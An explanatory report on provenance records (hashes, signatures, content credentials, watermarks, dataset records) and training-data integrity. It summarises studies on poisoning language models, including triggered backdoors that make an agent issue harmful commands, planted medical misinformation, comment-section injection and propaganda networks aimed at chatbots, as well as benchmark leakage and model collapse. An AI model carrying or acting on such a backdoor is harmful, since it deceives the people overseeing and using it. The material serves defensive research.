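# Content provenance standards and the integrity of AI training data

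## How training data is assembled and what a provenance record can say about it

A training corpus is the text, images, audio or video that a developer uses to train an AI model. A language model may learn from several trillion tokens (words and word fragments), and an image generator from a hundred million or more captioned pictures. Nobody could commission that much material, so developers take most of it from the open web, where anyone can publish and few pages include reliable information about who made them or with what tools.

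A provenance record is any record of where data came from and what people did to it afterwards. Such records could help a corpus builder keep out planted material and undisclosed machine-written text. Their usefulness depends heavily on when the builder reads them, because the usual way of building a corpus destroys much of the evidence.

### One page and one photograph

A beekeeper writes a web page about treating hives for mites and adds a photograph of one of her hives. She controls the wording and the picture, and she can use a small file on her site, robots.txt, to ask particular crawlers (programs that follow links and save what they find) to stay away. Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation whose archives underlie much of the public training text for language models, runs such a crawler and publishes a new archive about once a month. The October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages.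 If the beekeeper edits her page after it has been archived, the archived copy does not change.

From here on, the corpus builder makes the decisions. Many developers release their finished models but not the training data. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, publishes both. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents how web text reached the institute's language models of the same name, starting from 104 Common Crawl archives that run to the end of 2024.

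First, a text extraction program removes menus, layout and code and keeps the running text. This step also removes the photograph and anything in the page's code about its author, unless the builder saves them separately. Simple rules then remove pages that are too short or too long, full of symbols, repetitive, not in English, or on a blocklist of spam and adult sites. These rules cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion.

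The team then removed exact copies, which made up 67% of the remaining pool. Next they removed near-copies, such as one article on two sites with different headers, keeping only the most recently crawled version from each group. As a result, if a content farm copied the beekeeper's page a year after she wrote it, the corpus may well hold the farm's copy, under the farm's address. Finally, the team cut long passages that recur across documents, which left 9.7 billion documents.

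Next, a small classifier scored each page by how closely it resembled samples of helpful explanation and conversation, and the team sorted the pool into 24 topics with 20 quality grades in each. The score measures resemblance, so a page of false claims about mites could do well if it reads like a good answer. To choose the mixture, the team trained many small models on different proportions of topics and sources and used the results to predict which blend would work best. Web pages made up 76.1% of the resulting 5.93 trillion tokens, alongside academic papers, code, mathematics and encyclopaedia articles. Within a topic, the team could drop the lowest-graded pages entirely and include the best up to seven times. About 3.15 billion web documents contributed text, roughly one in eighty of those the team started with. People wrote the rules and set the thresholds, but they didn't need to read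 each page.

The beekeeper's photograph passes through more hands. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) traces the route for CommonPool, a public list of 12.8 billion image links with captions. In the paper's terms, the beekeeper is the data owner. A data host runs the server that delivers the file, often as part of a delivery network whose address reveals little about her. A dataset curator takes the image link from Common Crawl's archive along with the alt text, the short description that a page's author attaches to a picture, but ignores the address of the page where the picture appeared. The curator downloads and filters the images, but publishes only the links and captions. A dataset user who wants to train a model must then download everything again, perhaps years later. By then, whoever controls the link may have removed the photograph or replaced it. When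 Lee and colleagues audited the smallest version of CommonPool, 9.8 million of its 12.8 million links still led to an image.

Builders of image datasets also filter heavily. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026), in *MONET*, cut 2.9 billion image–text pairs to 103.8 million. They dropped small pictures and, from their two largest sources, pictures that a scoring model rated as unattractive. They also removed near-duplicates, images from known stock-photo sites, and anything that at least one of several classifiers flagged as unsafe. Four models then wrote new captions, so the text paired with an image may no longer be the original. Resizing is also routine, and it produces a different file even when the picture looks the same to a viewer. In the experiments behind *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026), every training image had a shorter side of 256 pixels.

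### Poisoning and contamination

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) uses the term data poisoning for attacks in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. The aim is to make the model behave as the attacker wants. For example, the seller of a useless mite remedy might post dozens of enthusiastic pages under different names, hoping that chatbots will learn to recommend it. Some attackers want a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as an odd phrase in the user's question. To use a backdoor, the attacker has to get the trigger into both the training samples and the model's later input.

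Contamination, which can happen without an attacker, is the unintended presence in a corpus of two different kinds of material. One is unlabelled machine-generated content. For example, a hobbyist might ask a chatbot for a page on winter feeding and post it under his own name. The problem is the missing label, since builders often add machine-generated material on purpose. Ettinger and colleagues filled more than half of a 100-billion-token second training stage with synthetic exercises, questions and worked reasoning, and Aubin and colleagues added 13.8 million generated images. In both cases the builders knew which items were synthetic and could choose how many to include.

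The other kind is leaked test questions. Researchers measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. For example, a teacher posts some of those questions with solutions as course material, a crawler saves the page, and the next model trains on the answers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists teaching materials, blog posts, solution write-ups and scraped copies of the benchmark files among the common routes. The model's score on such questions then reflects recall rather than capability, which is how *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) defines the problem. Some developers do this deliberately to climb a leaderboard, but they mislead the people who read the score, not the corpus builder, who knows the questions are there.

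Whether an adversary is involved matters a great deal for provenance. The seller of the mite remedy chooses which marks her pages carry, and she will choose whatever gets them accepted. The hobbyist with the chatbot has no such aim, so he would probably leave any mark his software added.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash is a short value that a program computes from a file and that changes if any part of the file changes. Under SHA-256, a widely used method, a file containing only the word "hello" has a 64-character hash that begins 2cf24dba. With a capital H, the hash begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as the first, so two files with equal hashes can be treated as identical in practice. *CuraWeb* (2026), a corpus of English web text, removed exact copies by hashing 184.9 billion documents and keeping one for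 each distinct hash, which left 41.4 billion.

A hash that changes whenever a file changes can't be used to recognise a resized photograph, so dataset builders use fingerprints, also called soft hashes, which stay the same or nearly the same when somebody compresses or shrinks a picture. Fingerprints can find likely matches but cannot show that a file is intact.

A hash also doesn't show who computed it. If the beekeeper prints her photograph's hash next to the photograph, an intruder who swaps the picture can swap the hash too. A digital signature addresses this with a pair of keys, one that the beekeeper's software keeps secret and a matching one that it makes public. The software hashes the photograph and uses the secret key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed this exact file, and the check fails if an intruder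 changes even one pixel.

He could, however, make his own pair of keys, sign his replacement and announce that the public key is hers. The checker therefore needs a certificate, which is a statement, signed by an issuer, that a particular public key belongs to a particular person, organisation or product. The checking program holds a trust list of the issuers whose certificates it accepts. Web browsers check in much the same way that a site really belongs to the bank it appears to represent. A signature that passes shows only that somebody with a key that an accepted issuer had tied to a name approved the file. A thief with a stolen key, or a customer of a careless issuer, can also produce such a signature.

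### Three kinds of record

A content credential combines these tools for a single file. The format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. According to C2PA (2025), a credential contains assertions (for example, that the signer's program created or edited the picture), a hash that ties them to the file, and a signature over the whole. It records that this signer made these statements about this exact file. The format suits pictures, audio, video and documents such as PDFs better than loose text. Credentials are also easy to lose. C2PA notes that social media platforms that display resized copies routinely remove or corrupt them.

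A watermark here means an imperceptible statistical pattern in generated content, not the visible stamp that a photo agency prints across its previews. A detector, usually with a secret key, looks for the pattern, and a positive result indicates, with some chance of error, that the content came from a generator that uses this watermark. Because the pattern is in the pixels or words themselves, it can survive changes that would detach a credential. According to *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a watermark in media can also carry a reference number that leads to a fuller record.

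A dataset record describes the sources, licences, processing steps, versions and hashes of a whole collection. One established form is the datasheet, which covers why and how the data was collected, what it contains and what it is suited to. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) recommends one for every training dataset. It also distinguishes lineage, the history of what happened to the data, from the broader question of who created the data and with what rights. The published account of Olmo 3 documents lineage well, but it can provide little about the beekeeper beyond a web address and a crawl date, and after deduplication the address may be the wrong one. A dataset record can, however, cover every item in the corpus, including the great majority that never carried a mark. It gives the compiler's own account of what they did,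 and a reader cannot be sure that the compiler wrote it unless the compiler signed it.

### Four questions

Suppose a builder finds the photograph of the hive with one or more of these records attached. The builder can ask whether the file is unchanged, who vouches for it, whether a machine was involved, and whether it is true or harmless. A good answer to one question is easily mistaken for a good answer to the next.

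Whether the file is unchanged is the easiest of these questions to answer, provided somebody specifies the starting point. A matching hash shows that the file is the same as when somebody recorded the hash. If the beekeeper had already retouched the picture by then, a match shows only that the retouched version is unchanged. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the hash stops matching whether a platform shrank the image or a forger altered it. The builder also has to check the pictures before resizing them, because none will match afterwards.

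A signature and its certificate indicate who vouches for the file. That may be a camera maker, a software company or a newspaper that ran the picture, and none of these vouches for quite the same thing as the beekeeper would. A watermark can identify at most the operator of a generator, and a hash in an unsigned list doesn't identify anyone.

All three records can help show whether a machine was involved in making an item. A credential may state it, a detector may find a watermark, and a dataset record may label an entire source as synthetic. But a missing mark is not evidence that no machine was involved. Darapaneni and colleagues make this point about credentials, which screenshots and re-encoding remove, and it also holds for watermarks, since many generators add none. Young and colleagues expect most media to become a blend of captured and generated material, so the more useful question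 may soon be which parts a machine made, as with an image of a real hive under an AI-generated sky.

A provenance record cannot establish that content is true or harmless. According to C2PA, credentials do not judge even whether the provenance information is true; a successful check means that the information is well formed, free from tampering and signed by someone on a known trust list. So a signer can lie about how a picture was made. Young and colleagues add that valid provenance does not prove that the content is true, so an honest signer can vouch for a mistaken caption. The seller of the mite remedy could write every page herself without AI, obtain a certificate and sign them all, and the unaltered files, with her name attached, would still poison the training data. Careful content can also lack a record, as the beekeeper's page does.

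Harm in a training corpus often comes from how files combine or how the model is later tested, rather than from any one file. One glowing review of a remedy probably won't influence a model, but several hundred might. A leaked test question is usually accurate, written by a person and posted openly by a teacher with nothing to hide. It does damage only because someone will later test the model with the same question. A provenance record can identify who vouches for a file, but the builder needs other information to judge how far to trust that signer.

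## Deciding which poisoning attacks an origin record could catch

Before choosing a check, a corpus builder needs to know how many poisoned documents would do damage and how they would get into the corpus. Recent experiments suggest that a few hundred are enough for some attacks. Until 2025, researchers mostly measured poison as a share of the corpus, which made large models look fairly safe. An attacker who needed 0.1% of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's would have to write nearly six billion tokens and get them all past the filters.

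### How much poison an attack needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch to test whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned documents in the training data or on their number. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the values set during training), and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each corpus. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

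The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. The team found the same pattern when they planted a different backdoor, a switch from English to German, in a partly trained model, and when they poisoned the much smaller datasets that developers use for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a chosen task. Raising the number of clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

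After the first long pass over web text, developers put a model through post-training, in which it learns to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and use tools. Souly and colleagues state that they have not shown that any of their attacks survives realistic post-training. When they continued training on clean web text, the backdoor slowly weakened.

A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether a backdoor survives later training. They poisoned only the web text, then used clean data for every later stage, which trained each model to operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was designed to make the model issue a harmful command when it saw a trigger. When 0.1% of the text was poisoned, the largest model (4 billion parameters) issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts with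 one type of trigger and on 10.5% with another. It almost never did so without a trigger, and ordinary capability tests did not reveal the backdoor.

That attack used roughly half a million poisoned documents. With only 2,500, the weaker trigger and a single training run, the command still appeared on 1.4% of prompts. So a backdoor can survive clean post-training, but neither study shows that 250 documents are enough to create one that does.

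Not every backdoor survives later training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor during fine-tuning, and a later round of clean training on preferred and rejected answers deactivated it. Hu and colleagues used the same training method, with data from the same public collection, but their backdoor remained almost intact. The results may differ because the deactivated backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, which safety training is designed to prevent. Hu and colleagues' backdoor involved a stray computer command, which safety examples probably do little to discourage.

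An attacker may not want a trigger. A team at New York University planted medical misinformation that could affect any user who asked about the subject, and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They simulated the attack on the Pile, a popular public training dataset, according to NYU Langone, the university's health system. TechSpot reports that they chose 60 medical topics and replaced some of the genuine material with convincing falsehoods written by a chatbot.

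They then looked for the smallest amount of misinformation that still had an effect. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes their finding that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation raised harmful content by 4.8%. That took 2,000 articles, which cost US$5 to generate. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the poisoning. The team had more success checking the model's answers against a database of established medical relationships, which caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, although by the figures in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* nearly one in five of the alarms was false.

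The New York team estimated that an attack on a model trained on two trillion tokens would need 40,000 articles. They assumed that the amount of poison must grow with the training data, while Souly and colleagues found that it need not. Both could be right about their own kind of attack. Clean text almost never contains the trigger phrase, so adding more of it does little to dilute a backdoor, whereas false claims about vaccines have to compete with many true ones. If that explanation holds, the seller of the mite remedy has an easier job than someone attacking vaccines, because so few people write about mite remedies that a few hundred pages could be most of a model's training data on the subject.

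### How poisoned documents get in

The simplest way to poison training data is to publish a website and wait for crawlers to collect it. Another is to write on other people's websites. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies comment sections, where a program can post the same message on thousands of pages. The paper also introduces HalfLife, a method that estimates how much of the planted text would reach a finished corpus by multiplying the probabilities that a page accepts comments, that the comment survives text extraction, and that the page then passes the filters.

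The team scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl archive and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced existing comments in the saved copies with planted ones instead of posting anything live. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The filters, which came from the pipeline behind Olmo 3, then passed 5.5% of the pages. Multiplying these three rates gives about 0.13%, or roughly one page in 750.

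0.13% of the documents in Common Crawl is more than all of Wikipedia contributes to the Olmo 3 data. To place 250 poisoned documents, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, most of which would have no comment section. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million and consider that feasible with automated posting. The true number could be higher, since many sites block automated comments in ways that a saved page doesn't show, and other developers' filters may be stricter.

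The filters did little to separate planted comments from real ones. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than the poisoned versions. Filters of this kind score a whole page, so a page with a good article can pass despite a bad comment. Some builders also have a model rewrite web text before training. In the team's tests, this rewriting removed gibberish and other odd strings, but about two thirds of the planted false claims kept their meaning.

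Poisoned text can get into training data without having much lasting effect on the model. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one brand over a rival. When this text made up 0.1% of tokens, the highest dose tested, the largest model preferred the promoted brand 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After instruction tuning, the gap shrank to less than three percentage points, and larger models generally kept less of the effect than small ones. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models more likely to retain the backdoor. The two teams planted very different things, and neither used models nearly as large as today's best, so it's hard to say which trend a large developer should expect.

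*Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), provides evidence of what is already in the archives. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI tools to publish millions of items, and DFRLab believes that its purpose is almost certainly to influence chatbots. The auditors could find only 37 articles from its English-language site in Common Crawl in November 2024, but about 40,000 a year later. The site publishes a full directory of its pages for crawlers, which makes them easy to collect.

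No one knows yet whether a model has learned from Pravda's articles. To test for memorised text, the auditors gave a large Meta model, Llama 3.1 405B, the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it continued with the rest. They used older material because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before Pravda published most of its articles. The model reproduced, almost word for word, an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It reproduced nothing from a different Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. A page can be in the archive and still leave no visible trace in the model, perhaps because Meta filtered it out.

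The same audit found an accidental defence. Glassbridge, a network of sites that distributes Chinese state media under other names, builds many of its pages with scripts that run in the reader's browser. Common Crawl doesn't run scripts, so it saved those pages without the article text. It did save the text of press releases on the network's sites, and the Meta model could reproduce one that a Chinese state channel had issued about its own documentary.

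### What a content filter would have to achieve

Suppose an attack needs 250 documents in the finished corpus. If a check stops 90% of the attacker's documents, the attacker must post 2,500 for an average of 250 to get through. If it stops 99%, the attacker must post 25,000. In general, the number to post is 250 divided by the share the check misses.

| Share of poisoned documents stopped | Documents the attacker must post | Cost of writing them at the New York team's price |
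|---|---|---|
| 0% | 250 | $0.63 |
| 90% | 2,500 | $6.25 |
| 99% | 25,000 | $62.50 |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | $625 |

The check has therefore added only about sixty dollars to the cost of writing. The attacker also has to host the pages or open the accounts, and someone is more likely to notice 25,000 pages than 250. The check would also defeat an attacker who didn't know about it. A 90% filter would let through only 25 of 250 documents, and even 100 were too few in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. But an attacker who can get hold of the filter can keep rewording the text until it passes, and some developers publish their filters. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need to catch nearly everything.

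Filters may be unable to detect some poisoned data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) poisoned fine-tuning datasets to make the resulting model favour a particular person, country or religion, then tested 11 defences that work on the data. These included a filter given a full description of the attack and a rewrite of every answer by another model. None reliably stopped the attack. The main filters never flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, and they flagged clean examples about as often. The same filters worked against several older attacks, so they were reasonable ones to test.

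This result doesn't carry over directly to web text. In the main experiments, every example in the set was poisoned, and success depended on the share of poisoned examples, not the number, so a few hundred such documents among billions of web pages might have no effect. The result is more relevant to a developer who takes a complete fine-tuning set from a contractor or a public repository. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance with statistical checks on the dataset and audits of the trained model. Their own audits sometimes detected a hidden preference, but did much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

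The US intelligence research agency IARPA spent several years studying how to find and remove backdoors after training. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), calls complete removal unsolved. It also describes the usual detection methods as obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models. The report recommends several layers of defence, including careful data sourcing. Hu and colleagues put more weight on checking an agent's commands before they run, which they think is more practical because nobody can guarantee clean data.

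### When it helps to drop a whole source

A builder who knows that a source is hostile can remove everything from it, including documents that no filter would have recognised. The Pravda network is the best case for filtering by source. One rule blocking its web addresses would remove all 40,000 archived articles, and nobody would have to decide which of them were false.

Someone still has to find out that the source is hostile, and even a weak filter can help with this. Suppose a filter recognises only one poisoned document in a hundred, and an attacker has put 250 of them on one site. The chance that the filter flags at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%. Deleting only the flagged documents would remove two or three, but a builder who has kept the web addresses can investigate the site and remove all 250. In a case like this the origin record is much more useful than the filter, but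 the builder needs the filter, or a tip from someone like DFRLab, to know which site to investigate.

The calculation assumes that the filter flags poisoned documents more often than clean ones. If it flags both equally often, as happened with Phantom Transfer, every large site will collect flags and the builder will learn nothing from them. The calculation also assumes that the poisoned documents are concentrated on a few domains. An attacker who rents 250 domains and puts one document on each will lose only one document per discovery.

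Comments are worse still, because the source on record is innocent. If the mite remedy seller praises her product in a comment under the beekeeper's article, the corpus will contain a poisoned document with the beekeeper's address on it. Dropping the beekeeper's site would remove all of her advice but only one comment, and the seller has left the same comment on thousands of other sites. The builder needs a record of who contributed each part of the page. Graf and colleagues suggest extracting comments separately or leaving them out, comparing copies of a page from different crawls to see what strangers have added, and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account.

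Large platforms raise the same difficulty. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group about data poisoning that gained 46,000 followers between January and August 2026. It also reports that misinformation groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that President Trump had died of rabies. Search summaries draw on live pages, so this isn't evidence that any model trained on the story. But few builders would want to exclude all of Reddit, where people write about their own experience in their own words, to remove one group. To exclude only that group, they would need the name of the account or forum, which a record that lists only the domain doesn't include.

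Even when a source is easy to identify, the builder may need to keep its text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) matched a large public web corpus against a database of state-controlled media and extracted 118 million articles, which shows that a plain list of outlets can identify such text without signatures or watermarks. In several languages with little text online, state media made up a substantial share of the web data, reaching 17.8% for Uyghur. A builder would have to choose between losing more than a sixth of the available Uyghur text and training a model that learned much of its Uyghur from governments.

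Checking where data came from is most useful when the poison is concentrated in sources the builder can do without, and much less so when the attacker has spread it across sources the builder wants. Attackers can choose to spread it, so builders who rely on blocking sources should expect them to move into comment sections and onto platforms.

Good records can also help after training. DFRLab argues that retraining is the only remedy for harmful material in a trained model. In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer a partial alternative by training a model to link its answers to tags that identify the dataset responsible. A developer can then trace a bad behaviour to its source and make the model refuse in cases that depend on that dataset, without retraining. This works only if the developer kept the sources apart and labelled them before training.

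### Excluding marked content or admitting only vouched-for content

A builder can exclude documents that carry an unwanted mark, such as a watermark from an AI generator or a content credential from a blocked publisher, and keep everything else. Alternatively, the builder can admit only documents with an acceptable record.

Exclusion works on people like the hobbyist, who have no reason to remove a mark. The mite remedy seller will leave it off, and her page would attract no suspicion because most web pages are unmarked. Better detectors wouldn't help, because her page has no mark to detect. Exclusion therefore helps against contamination, but it catches only careless poisoning attackers.

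If a builder requires every document to have an origin record, an attacker can no longer simply leave the record off and must obtain one from somebody the builder trusts. But the requirement also excludes honest authors who have no record, and nearly all of them have none. A beekeeper who writes about bees, for example, has no particular reason to get a signature. The builder would lose most of the material that current language models learn from.

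A looser version is to choose the sources by hand. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text in *The Common Pile v0.1*, which shows that a corpus of selected sources can be large. But they selected sources for the right to use the text, not for whether an attacker could have written it. Wikipedia, for example, is openly licensed, but anyone can edit it. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could tamper with up to 6.5% of its tokens.

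Trusted sources can also be wrong without any attacker. TechSpot notes that even PubMed, the standard index of medical research, contains treatments that doctors have since abandoned. Once builders admit only certain sources, those sources also become the obvious targets. An attacker might steal a publisher's signing key, take over an editor's account, or change a file after a curator has put it on a list, and the poisoned data would still carry a valid origin record.

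Most builders will probably settle somewhere in between. Hu and colleagues mention preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight, which keeps the beekeeper's page but limits how much any one stranger can contribute. A builder could also save the strictest rules for data where poison would do the most damage for its size. Fine-tuning sets are an obvious candidate because they are small enough to trace to their suppliers. Top-graded web pages that a builder plans to repeat several times are another.

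### Attack routes and the records that could reveal them

| Attack route | Record that could reveal it | When the record fails |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker publishes on their own sites, as the Pravda network does | Web addresses in the dataset record, compared with a list of known hostile sites | The attacker opens new domains, or other sites copy the text |
| The attacker comments on other people's pages | A dataset record that separates comments from the main text, or older copies of the same page | Text extraction merges the comment with the article, under the honest owner's address |
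| The attacker posts on a popular platform | Account name, forum and date, saved with each post | The builder saved only the platform's domain, or the attacker uses many accounts |
| The attacker pays for a press release | A record of the client who paid for it | The record names only the company that distributed it |
| The attacker generates poisoned text or images with AI | A watermark or a content credential | The attacker uses a generator that adds neither, or removes them |
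| The attacker changes a file after a curator has listed it | A hash from the time of listing | The curator never recorded one, or recorded it after the change |
| A supplier delivers a poisoned fine-tuning set | A signed dataset record that names the supplier and the model that wrote the examples | The supplier lies in the record, or nobody has reason to suspect the set |
| A trusted source publishes something false or harmful | No record reveals it in advance; a signature helps the builder find the source's other documents later | Nobody discovers the problem |
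| An attacker hijacks a trusted source | Older copies or hashes that show an unexpected change, or notice that an issuer has cancelled the certificate | The poisoned document is new, so there is nothing to compare it with, and the stolen key produces a valid signature |

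## Deciding how much machine-generated and test material must be kept out

The harm from machine-written text depends on how much of the training data it makes up. A few hundred pages of undisclosed chatbot text would make no noticeable difference to a corpus of billions, although the same number of poisoned documents can plant a backdoor. A builder therefore needs to know how much of the web is now machine-written, and how much of that text a model can learn from before it performs worse. Leaked test questions are a separate problem, because a handful of pages can spoil a whole test.

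### How much of the web is machine-written

Most machine-written pages carry no mark, so researchers count them with text classifiers, programs that judge from the wording whether a model wrote a passage. A classifier misses some machine-written pages and flags some human ones by mistake. If a share *p* of all pages is machine-written, then

flagged share = *p* × catch rate + (1 − *p*) × false alarm rate

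and a researcher who knows both rates can solve for *p*.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of this correction to 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl archives in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). They estimate that in August 2026, about 24% of pages with at least 500 characters of text had text that a model had written or edited. The figure was 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English. The overall share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 in the two years before.

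To measure false alarms, the team ran their classifiers on pages archived before 2022, when hardly anyone published machine-written text. The main classifier, an open model from the company Pangram, flagged 4.5% of the old English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. On a benchmark of labelled texts, it caught 72% of fully machine-written texts in English but only 36% in other languages, so the non-English estimate depends heavily on the correction.

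Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, used the same open model and got a much lower figure of 10% for 10,000 English pages crawled in July 2026. They didn't correct for missed pages, but correcting with a 72% catch rate and their own false alarm rate of about 1% would raise the figure only to about 13%. They seem to have used a stricter cut-off, which would miss more pages, and the other study's 500-character minimum may also matter. It isn't clear from either study why the two estimates for English are so far apart.

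Estimates for new pages are higher. Bestvater and colleagues flagged 35% of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but the Pew Research Center, which published the study, notes that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date and that these aren't a random selection. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, avoided this problem by using the Internet Archive's earliest saved copy of each page. They also estimated about 35%, for English-language websites that were new in mid-2025. The commercial Pangram classifier they used made no mistakes in their own tests on texts of more than 50 words, but they tried only 20 machine-written and 20 human texts at each length, too few to detect an error rate of a few per cent.

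The highest estimate comes from the marketing agency Graphite. Its *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers only English articles and lists, and estimates that 50% were mainly machine-written in the first quarter of 2026, a share almost unchanged for five quarters. Graphite averaged the results of three commercial classifiers, which wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of articles from before ChatGPT. On average, each missed less than 2% of the articles Graphite had generated as a test. However, nobody had edited those test articles, as a publisher's staff often would.

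A builder can avoid much machine-written text without a classifier. Visokay and colleagues found it on 27.5% of pages from the least-linked sites, which include most small businesses and personal websites, compared with 11.6% of pages from the few hundred best-connected domains and about 6% from US government and university domains. Dates are more useful, because an archive from 2021 contains almost no machine-written pages. Olmo 3's deduplication step discards some of this evidence because it keeps the most recently crawled copy of a text. A builder who also saved each text's earliest crawl date would know which texts are older than ChatGPT.

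### Model collapse, step by step

The best-known argument for keeping machine-written text out of training data is the risk of model collapse, in which models lose variety and accuracy as each is trained on the output of earlier ones. A very simple "model" can show how this happens.

Suppose honey yields in the beekeeper's region follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 20 kg per hive and a standard deviation of 5 kg (variance 25). A researcher records the yields of ten hives and fits a bell curve with the same mean and variance as those ten yields, which is the first model. She then discards the real records, samples ten invented yields from the curve, and fits a second curve to them. She fits the third curve to ten yields sampled from the second, and so on.

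Small samples tend to miss the extremes. In about 63% of samples of ten hives, no hive yields less than 10 kg or more than 30 kg. The usual variance formula compensates for this on average, so the mean variance stays at 25 over many repetitions of the whole experiment. But a few very high results pull that mean up, and the median after one fit is only 23.2. The changes also multiply from one fit to the next, so a variance that halves and then rises by half ends at three quarters of its starting value.

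| Number of fits | Median standard deviation with 10 yields per fit (kg) | Median standard deviation with 1,000 yields per fit (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 10 | 2.87 | 4.98 |
| 20 | 1.61 | 4.95 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 4.88 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 4.76 |

After 50 fits with ten yields each, the model typically produces nearly identical hives. Larger samples slow the process but don't stop it. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that the variance shrinks to zero with probability one for any fixed sample size of three or more.

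Language models can lose rare facts and turns of phrase from one generation to the next. Something that occurs once in a million sentences has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of a million, and a later model that learns only from that sample can't recover it.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues tested how training on machine-generated text affects a small language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated the process. The first model had a perplexity of 34, where a lower score means the model predicts real text better. Later models, trained without any of the original text, scored 20 to 28 points higher. When the team kept a random 10% of the original text in each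 round, the models got only slightly worse.

### What happens when the old data stays

Older web pages stay online when developers release new models. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore compared the *Nature* team's procedure, which replaces earlier data with each model's output, with one that adds the output to everything collected before. They trained models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. The error on held-out stories rose with every generation when data was replaced, but stayed level or fell when it accumulated.

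They also proved a result for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of *d* inputs. Each generation supplies *T* examples, and random noise with variance σ² disturbs the answers. The first model's expected error, beyond the noise that no model can predict, is

*E* = σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1)

If each generation's data replaces the last, the error after *n* generations is *E* × *n*, a result that *Model Collapse Demystified* (2024) had already established. If the data accumulates, the error is

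*E* × (1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/*n*²)

which never exceeds *E* × π²/6, or about 1.64 times the first model's error. After ten generations, replacement has multiplied the error by 10 and accumulation by 1.55. The difference arises because the tenth batch is only a tenth of the accumulated data. Its noise shifts the fitted weights a tenth as much, and squaring that shift gives a hundredth of the error.

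When Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the old data with ever larger sets of purely synthetic data, the error still grew without limit, though slowly. Adding synthetic data to the old data worked less well for images. A model trained on celebrity faces got gradually worse even with the old pictures included, and stopped producing details such as glasses.

### What later work settled and reopened

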